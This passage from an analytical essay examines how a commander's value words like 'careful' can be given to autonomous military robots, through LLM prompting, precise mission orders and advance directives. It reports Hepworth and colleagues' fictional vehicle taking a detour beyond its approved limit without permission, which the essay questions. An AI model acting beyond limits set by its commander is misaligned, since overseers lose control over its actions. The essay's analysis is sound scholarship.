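| Valley road | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Hill track | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| New bypass | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

The robot takes the hill track, although the bypass is just as safe for people, better for the load and much faster. The formula penalises the bypass for being faster than the commander asked. Matching a target makes sense for imitating a person's style, but a commander who accepts a slow run doesn't usually want slowness for its own sake. If the program counts only shortfalls from the target, the robot takes the bypass.

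An engineer can find this mistake because the scores and the formula are visible. Adams and colleagues' method also allows other formulas, and a user can change the target without running the model again. Scoring takes longer than a single prompt, so a robot would do better to score its routes before setting off than when it reaches a crowd.

### Whether medics trust a model that shares their values

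In the Moment also tested whether people prefer to delegate to a system that decides as they would. For *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues recruited 75 US military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and reported results for 64. The researchers measured four attributes: how much each person favours patients who were not to blame for the situation, how much they favour their own unit, how much they protect themselves, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have.

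Each participant then saw decisions from a model set to a profile close to their own, one set to a very different profile, and one with no target profile. The model with a target matched it significantly better than the model without one on all four attributes. Participants trusted a model more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so resemblance accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Participants who had to choose between the matched model and the one without a target chose the matched one 85% of the time.

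The 85% comes from a choice between two machines, so it doesn't show how often a medic would let either of them decide. DARPA has a separate goal, also 85%, for the share of decisions that people delegate, up from 60% in the programme's first phase, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). DARPA originally planned to use mass-casualty triage for the second phase, but Kitware describes its work in that phase as cybersecurity, where the system weighs confidentiality, integrity and availability.

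British researchers ran trials with In the Moment's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Participants reviewed decisions that appeared to come from a lead medic and said whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI system, set either to match their priorities or to differ from them. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence science laboratory (Dstl), describes this design, but Dstl had not yet published the results.

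Trust is an ambiguous measure for a commander. A medic who favours her own unit may trust a machine that does the same, whether or not the machine should favour that unit. The supply robot would also have to reflect its commander's values, which the driver walking beside it may not share. If the driver is more cautious, a robot that reflects those values perfectly could seem reckless to him.

### Driving styles

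Programs that drive cars already have settings for speed, gaps and lane changes, so a language model only needs to choose among them. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026) describes such a system for Apollo, an open-source driving program. The researchers tested many combinations of settings in simulation and measured the resulting lane changes. They grouped similar results and ranked them by intensity to obtain sets of settings for aggressive, normal and conservative driving.

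When a passenger gives an order, the software adds similar orders from a stored collection to the model's prompt. These are meant to help with indirect requests, such as "my flight leaves in an hour". The model then selects a driving style, and Apollo changes lanes with the matching settings.

Here an engineer can inspect the definition of "aggressive", which is the settings in its group. How the model chooses a style from the passenger's sentence is undefined, but the worst mistake it can make is to choose the wrong one of three tested styles. The definition is also relative, because "aggressive" means the most intense of the combinations the researchers tried. If they had tried milder combinations, "aggressive" would have been milder too.

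*LLM4AD* (2024) describes a system, tested in a real car, in which a language model on a remote server turns a spoken command into a short program that changes the car's target speed and how it follows its path. Lane keeping and adaptive cruise control stay on. The system stores passengers' evaluations of the drive and uses them to adjust its response to later commands. This lets it learn that one passenger's "hurry" is milder than another's, but the values no longer come from a short, tested list. Because the model runs remotely, the supply robot would also lose the service whenever its radio link failed.

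Experiments suggest that these instructions change driving in the expected direction. *A Survey for Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that a planner told to drive "aggressively" or "conservatively" varied both its speed and the riskiness of its actions. In ordinary text, "aggressive" may mean taking more risk, but most passengers who use the word in a car want to arrive sooner. Another system in the survey could reject a passenger's command based on traffic rules, a check that Tesla's rolling stop lacked.

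### Software that reads a whole statement of intent

A commander usually tells a subordinate to be "careful" as part of a longer order. *How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for commanders who want a planning system to test many courses of action in a simulated war game. The planning system needs a score to compare the results, and that score has to depend on what the commander wants. At present somebody programs the intent by hand.

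The tool analyses the language and grammar of a freely written statement to extract the relevant information. It then shows the commander what it has found in a visual back-brief and derives a measure of effectiveness, a formula the simulator can use to score each course of action. The researchers devised a numerical test of how well the tool interpreted the intent, and also demonstrated the tool to platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade. The officers were pleasantly surprised by its interpretation and liked being able to check it.

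This approach recovers some of what prompting loses, because the commander writes freely but the result is a formula an engineer can read. An order for the supply robot might be "Get the medicine to the clinic before noon, and be careful around the market." A useful back-brief would show the clinic, the deadline and a zone around the market with a speed limit. If the zone were too small, the commander could enlarge it. If the tool had dropped "be careful", the commander might not notice, because people check what is on a screen more readily than what is missing. A simple remedy would be to list any words the tool could not use.

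Officers can like a tool even if its formula ranks plans badly, so a stronger test would compare the tool's ranking of plans with the commander's own, using the rank correlation that Winner and colleagues applied to human subordinates.

### War games and the effect of wording

A prompt can also give a model a character, such as a player who dislikes using force. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a war game about a conflict between the United States and China. The game had two moves, and the simulated and human players agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The simulations could not account for the players' backgrounds and personal preferences. A model given a description of a cautious team member may not reproduce any effect that person has on a human team's choices.

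The number of actions and their aggressiveness did change depending on whether the model was told to write out a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. An engineer could therefore make the simulated team more or less aggressive by changing only the format of the answer, without changing the description of the team's character. Some models were also more aggressive than others, although each was fairly consistent from one move to the next. These models date from 2024, and later ones may follow a character description more closely.

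The triage experiments have a related weakness. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which tests another method on triage questions, gives descriptions of high and low risk aversion. The high version begins with a military triage setting and a decision process "characterized by high risk aversion". The low version begins with a specialised algorithm that assists with triage. Because the descriptions differ in more than the level of risk aversion, the other wording may explain part of any difference in the answers.

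A commander won't use a laboratory's exact wording. One might say "be careful", another "take it steady" and a third "no heroics". An engineer could give the supply robot's model the same situation once with each of 20 such phrases. If 14 of them led to the hill track and six to the valley road, two phrases picked at random would produce the same route only 56% of the time. The commander would then have reason to use a fixed vocabulary on the radio, which would lose part of the advantage of ordinary language.

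### Checking the amount of care

Moving in the right direction is a weak requirement, since a robot told to be "careful" could meet it by slowing down 1%. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to check whether behaviour changes by the right amount. Researchers asked models whether patients needed emergency care, and repeated the question with seven ratios, stated in plain language, for how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer somebody unnecessarily. In separate conversations, they asked for the probability that the patient had an emergency.

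These two answers together show whether the model applied the ratio. If a missed emergency is *R* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the model should refer the patient whenever the probability is above

*p* = 1 / (1 + *R*)

Suppose the supply robot's commander says that losing the load on the short route is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary detour. The robot should take the detour whenever the chance of loss is above 10%. If the model estimates the chance at 20% and still sends the robot by the short route, it has not followed the instruction, even if its explanation sounds careful.

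The same study also describes an alternative in which the model supplies only the probability and a line of ordinary code compares it with the 10% threshold. The value judgement is then a visible number again, and choosing it raises all the difficulties of choosing a weight. The engineer still has to check the probabilities, because a model that consistently reported half the true risk would make the robot take more risk than any chosen threshold was meant to allow.

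### Keeping the word within other limits

A prompt that strengthens one value can also weaken something the commander never meant to change. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are more serious. When the prompt doesn't specify a value, the model treats the thief first. When it is prompted for high moral desert, the principle of rewarding good conduct and punishing bad, it treats the other person first because of that person's "moral merit".

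This counts as a success in the experiment because the model followed its target. But the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, so a military medic who followed the model's reasoning would break that rule. In the British trials, the patients in the scenario about favouring one's own side had comparable injuries, so a preference could settle a tie without overriding medical need.

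The supply robot's software can remove forbidden options before passing the rest to the model, then check the model's choice. Deleting the bridge from the planner's map enforces the constraint, whereas the model can ignore a prompt to "stay off the bridge". Scores for following "careful" or "aggressive" don't measure how often a model would also have crossed the bridge, so experimenters would have to count those violations separately, preferably in situations where crossing has an obvious advantage.

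### Flexibility without a definition

The case for using a language model is strongest in situations that nobody wrote a rule for. Under the rule for villagers, the robot treats a motorcyclist riding alongside and a woman who has come for her medicine alike, as a person within five metres. A model given a description of the scene can respond to the difference. It might have the robot stop and give the woman her medicine, which most people would think sensible, but it might also have the robot give the medicine to anybody who asks. The triage and insurance studies offer little evidence on this. In those studies, the researchers gave the model a list of options and a complete description, whereas a robot has to work out both from its sensors.

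In exchange, the commander gives up a written rule that villagers can dispute in advance, so they can object only to particular runs of the prompted model. The model's explanation is a poor substitute for a rule because the model may give a different reason next time, and Hu and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reliably describe how it reached its answer.

Replacing the model can also change what "careful" means in practice, even if no one edits the order, because the same prompt can affect two models quite differently. An engineer should keep the model and the prompt fixed during a mission and treat any update as a change to the commander's guidance.

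A set of test cases can partly replace the missing definition. The commander approves an answer for each of perhaps 50 situations, and the engineer reruns them all after every change. If the model passes all 50, its failure rate in similar situations could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The commander might accept that rate for choosing a route but find it far too high for driving past children. In that case, the robot could use the model to choose among permitted routes and a fixed rule to set its distance from people.

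## Mission orders that leave value judgements to the commander

A commander who doesn't want software to interpret "careful" can leave the word out of the order. The robot then receives only precise tasks and limits that a person has approved. The commander must still decide, while writing the order, how much risk to accept and to whom.

### The Ethical Control project

Engineers at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California have worked on such orders for many years, mainly for unmanned submarines. These vehicles travel far from their commander and are often out of contact, so nobody can correct a misunderstanding during a mission. The aim, according to the school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, is for commanders to be confident that a robot will do what they order and nothing that they forbid.

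*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) models the robot's software on a ship's crew. The lowest level moves the rudder and runs the motors, as junior sailors would. The middle level carries out whole tasks, such as searching an area. The top level takes the captain's place and chooses the next task. Most of the ethical decisions belong at this level.

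Orders for the top level use a small vocabulary of tasks that both people and robots can carry out, such as searching an area, taking a sample or meeting another vehicle. The commander attaches constraints to a single task or to the whole mission. A commander who wants the robot to search "carefully" has to express that through these constraints.

Every task ends in success, failure or "constraint", and the order specifies what to do next in each case. "Constraint" means the robot has recognised that continuing would break a limit. "Failure" covers only final failures, so the task is still under way if an engine doesn't start at the first attempt.

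The third result is useful because breaking down and reaching a limit often call for different responses. The supply robot may have to go home if it can't climb the hill track, but the commander may prefer it to wait if it can cross the market only by passing too close to people.

An earlier paper, *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), also used the third result when time ran out or the robot couldn't tell whether the task had succeeded. The same next step then has to suit very different situations. A robot that can't tell whether the clinic has taken the medicine should probably stay and ask, while one that is about to drive into a crowd should back away.

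### A search mission at sea

One of the project's published examples sends an unmanned submarine to search two areas and collect an environmental sample. Without the third result, the order looks like this:

| Task | Next step after success | Next step after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | Task 3 | Task 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Task 4 | Task 4 |
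| 4. Meet a second vehicle in area C | Task 5 | Task 5 |
| 5. Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Abort |

The third result adds another branch to each task. If the first search would break a constraint, the submarine skips the sample and the second search and goes to meet the other vehicle. If the meeting would also break a constraint, it heads for the recovery position.

The order in the table allows 18 sequences of results. With the third result there can be no more than 243 (3⁵), because the submarine never attempts a task twice. A commander can work through them in a simulator by playing the robot's part and entering a result for each task. Early versions of the system banned loops to keep this possible. The 2022 version allows loops with a time limit, so a commander could order the supply robot to try the market again every ten minutes until noon.

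The word "careful" doesn't appear in the mission, but several numbers and conditions do its work:

| What needs care | Limit or requirement in the mission |
|---|---|
| Nearby ships | Be able to detect ships within 5,000 metres, and stay at least 1,000 metres from any it detects |
| Shipping lanes | Stay 1,000 metres to the side or at least 20 metres deep |
| The submarine itself | Keep all safety equipment fully functional |
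| Knowing its position | Keep navigational accuracy within acceptable limits |
| Thoroughness of the search | Have an 80% chance of detecting a target |

"Within acceptable limits" is no more precise than "careful". The robot needs a number, such as 50 metres, and somebody has to decide how large an error is acceptable.

Choosing the 80% also takes a value judgement, even though the figure is precise. A second sweep, if independent of the first, would raise the chance of detection to 96% and roughly double the time. A commander might be content with one sweep for a lost instrument but would probably want both for a missing diver.

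Some judgements are easier to handle by requiring permission than by setting a number. In 2017, Brutzman and colleagues listed permissions among the possible constraints, alongside no-fly zones and time limits. For example, the commander could tell the submarine, "ask me before taking a sample near a fishing boat". The commander can then wait to decide until they know what the boat is doing, but the submarine has to be in contact to ask.

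Precise numbers can also differ from the commander's description of them. An early draft of the project's work described a search at depths of 25 to 50 metres, but the machine-readable order allowed 75. The engineers' remedy for such errors is to have the commander approve the same version that the robot executes.

### Checking the order before launch

Before launch, a program checks the order against an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a mission and how they may be related. A mission must start with exactly one task, for example, and each result may lead to only one next task. A vehicle may take on a mission only if it can perform every task and recognise when it is about to break any constraint.

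Suppose the supply robot's order includes "stay five metres away from children", but the robot can't tell children from adults. The program should reject the order, so the commander learns of the problem before the robot leaves.

According to Brutzman and colleagues, the check can also prove that no permitted course of the mission breaks a constraint and that at least one might achieve the goals. This proof applies to the plan, and it assumes that the robot will correctly recognise an approaching breach at sea and that the commander has already settled any conflicts between priorities.

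The ontology also doesn't represent what each constraint means, so the program would accept a minimum distance from people of two centimetres as readily as one of two metres. The program could also miss a conflict between the submarine's limits. Suppose a ship heads straight for the submarine at 20 knots and the submarine's top speed is 3 knots. If the submarine detects the ship at 5,000 metres and turns away at the best angle, the ship still passes about 750 metres from it, ignoring depth. The submarine would need to travel at 4 knots to keep the required 1,000 metres.

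The project's ontology language, OWL, adds a technical difficulty. It treats missing information as unknown, not absent. If an order has no starting task, the reasoning program may infer that one exists but hasn't been stated. If an order has two starting tasks, such as "take the valley road" and "take the hill track", the program may infer that they are two names for the same task. The engineers have been exploring a different method of checking, partly to avoid such inferences.

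The project builds on practical experience, including sea trials with two unmanned submarines, *Phoenix* and *Aries*. These trials are evidence that robots can carry out structured missions at sea. The engineers introduced the third result after the trials and tested it in simulation. The sea trials therefore offer little evidence of how reliably a submarine recognises that it is about to break an ethical constraint.

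### Signing a directive in advance

A list of limits doesn't include the commander's reasons for choosing them. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a document called an advance control directive that would record both. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can sign an advance care directive to say which treatments they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders can be in a similar position when a machine acts too fast for them to follow, or does so little for so long that their attention lapses.

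The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. They run the machine through simulated missions, slowing fast decisions and speeding up slow ones so that people can follow them. The directive describes the machine, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out and who is responsible for each function. It also records the commander's goals, risk preferences and values. The commander who signs it needs to know the machine in detail. More senior commanders need to understand the main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility for the machine's use.

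Devitt therefore still uses the commander's style, but has people translate it before deployment. She expects orders to be conservative in some situations and more aggressive in others. For example, a commander might send a small drone close to an enemy position because the information is worth more than the drone.

For the supply robot, the directive might record the preference "I would rather the medicine came late than lose it". It would also set two parameters, a maximum estimated risk of 3% of losing the load and a maximum delay of four hours. If another officer later finds that the medicine spoils after two hours, they can tell from the recorded preference that the commander would want a different limit.

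Devitt acknowledges evidence that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that a machine won't change its mind about the agreement. That addresses only part of the problem, since the hill track may wash away after the commander signs, or the commander may have second thoughts on hearing how ill the patients are.

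The directive is still a proposal, and Devitt doesn't report a trial of it. She leaves its legal requirements to individual states. One of her less controversial examples, robots that enter tunnels to find and help trapped miners, would be a sensible place to start.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose giving the robot more freedom than either of these approaches. They criticise "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, which they take to mean that a person directly oversees a system and can intervene. Such oversight depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and waiting for a person slows the robot down. They would have the commander state an intent and limits, as in mission command, let the robot work out the rest, and remain accountable throughout.

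They then consider which principles of mission command a machine can meet, and revise an assessment that Robert Bunker made in 2020:

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
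| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Mutual trust isn't possible because a robot can't trust its commander, even though the commander can have confidence in the robot. The changes from "partly" to "yes" are a judgement about what machines could do, not a test result, and are based on recent research and a fictional mission.

The "yes" for shared understanding is the most doubtful. Hepworth and colleagues mean by it that a robot can hold a working model of the mission, its constraints and the commander's intent. But they write that researchers have measured shared understanding only in humans, and that nobody has yet defined a machine's understanding in this setting. A working model would help the supply robot act on "careful" only if it included what the commander wants to protect.

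Their case for risk acceptance is that machines are good at calculating and comparing risks. A robot may well estimate the chance of losing the medicine better than a tired officer can. But deciding that the patients should bear a 10% chance is a value judgement, and in the fictional mission the commander makes such judgements.

### The argument for keeping judgement human

Brutzman and colleagues require robots to be predictable and subject to human authority, and want specific people to be responsible and liable for what they do. These requirements support an argument for leaving value words out of orders:

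1. Only people can bear moral responsibility for what a robot does.
2. For every mission, therefore, identifiable people must be answerable for the results.
3. It is fair to hold them responsible only for results they could reasonably have foreseen.
4. To foresee the results, they must understand the order as the robot will carry it out, and be able to check where it leads.
5. They can't do this if software decides during the mission what a word like "careful" means.
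6. The commander should therefore settle such questions beforehand and give the robot only tasks and limits.

Few people in this debate dispute that responsibility belongs to humans. Pigeau and McCann based their account of command on that idea, and Devitt allows a possible exception only for sentient machines.

Deciding which human is responsible is harder. In 2017, Brutzman and colleagues wanted a single person to be accountable for how the mission is defined. But if the supply robot hits a villager because its distance sensor was faulty, the manufacturer may be more to blame than the commander. Devitt considers sharing responsibility among everyone who helped plan a mission, but concludes that in war it must remain with specific people so that others can judge whether the action was legitimate.

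The requirement that results be foreseeable protects commanders from blame for pure bad luck. It also obliges their advisers to keep them informed. According to Devitt, a commander who signs a directive after seeing only part of the relevant information hasn't made a free decision and can't be fully responsible for it. An engineer who knows that the robot often fails to detect people in fog must therefore tell the commander before the directive is signed.

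Checking every sequence of tasks helps the commander foresee results, but only in outline. The supply robot can frighten a dozen people on its way to the clinic and still report success. The commander approved "drive to the clinic" and knew what would happen after the robot succeeded, but may have had no idea how it would drive.

Commanders often fail to predict the decisions of their human subordinates, as in Shattuck's experiment, but they are responsible for those subordinates too, and armies still delegate to company commanders. Supporters of the argument can reply that a company commander shares responsibility for a bad decision, whereas a robot can't.

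The fifth premise applies to a language model that interprets "careful" as it goes along, but not to a menu on which "careful" always means staying four metres from people and driving at 1.5 km/h. The commander can check those limits in advance, so the word is only a label for them. The premise might not apply to fixed weights either, if the commander can see which routes they lead to. However, Brutzman and colleagues are wary of systems that use numerical rewards, because the reward for reaching a goal may outweigh the one for behaving ethically.

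Certification strengthens the case for precise orders. The software on *Phoenix* worked out its missions by logical inference from rules and facts, and the engineers couldn't test every possible result. They later switched to an approach that lets an inspector examine the whole plan. They still can't test every course that a search routine might take over unknown ground, so they set a time limit, after which the task counts as a failure and the robot moves on to the next step. A certificate for the whole plan is therefore little evidence of how well the robot searches or drives.

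### When the order doesn't fit the situation

Critics can object that precise orders work only for situations somebody foresaw, and that in others the robot may follow a useless instruction. Suppose the supply robot's order is to return to base if it can't stay two metres away from people. If a shepherd is eating lunch in the lane, the robot will take the medicine back to base, even though a human driver would ask him to move.

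The robot may instead act on a value that nobody told the commander about. Suppose the valley road is flooded and the order sets no limit on water depth. The driving software has its own limit of 20 centimetres, which an engineer chose to protect the motor. The water is 15 centimetres deep, so the robot drives through and soaks the medicine. Because the commander left "careful" out of the order, the engineer's limit determined whether the robot crossed.

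Lost communications make both problems worse, as Hepworth and colleagues illustrate with a fictional mission. An unmanned vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has chosen a partly covered route, put concealment ahead of speed and asked the vehicle to send a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3%. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves once the message arrives.

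The vehicle started the detour before the commander approved it. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and most people would probably want the vehicle to keep going. But if the vehicle may exceed 5% whenever it loses contact, 5% was never a firm limit, and the commander doesn't know whether it would also have accepted 20% or a more exposed route. The order is also ambiguous, because "notify me with a recommendation" could mean "tell me" or "wait for my answer".

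Supporters of precise orders would have the commander plan for loss of contact in the order, for example by adding "if you can't reach me within five minutes, accept a delay of up to 15%, but stay under cover". The same instruction applies to a fallen tree, a landslide or a broken-down truck, so nobody has to predict the specific obstacle. Brutzman and colleagues argue that people can ethically supervise robots without constant communications if the orders contain suitable constraints. The drawback of such a broad instruction is that the robot responds in the same way to different causes, such as a shepherd at lunch and a riot.

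The best way to deal with hidden values is to make them visible. Devitt's directive distinguishes the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised, so it would be clear who was responsible for the 20-centimetre limit. A commander won't read hundreds of default settings before every delivery, but an engineer could list the ones that affect people, property or the load and ask the commander to approve or change them.

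The commander can also decide not to send the robot. For a routine delivery, using a human driver instead may have little downside. In the evacuation, sending soldiers would put more people in danger and waiting might kill the casualty, so deciding not to send the robot is a value judgement too.

### The wording in the UN talks

Governments have discussed the human role in autonomous weapons for years in a UN group of experts. In April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues, citing a 2025 UN document, reported that the group had moved from the term "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The talks concern weapons, so this wording is not meant for an unarmed supply robot.

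The phrase requires both judgement and control, and a signed order may provide only judgement. A commander who sets every limit before launch has exercised judgement, but may not have control if nobody can reach the robot afterwards. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position Devitt summarises, wants people to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and to be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. A submarine out of radio contact would not meet that demand, no matter how precise its orders are.

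"Context-appropriate" also leaves much to interpretation. As with "careful and competent" in British law, somebody has to decide what the standard requires of each system.
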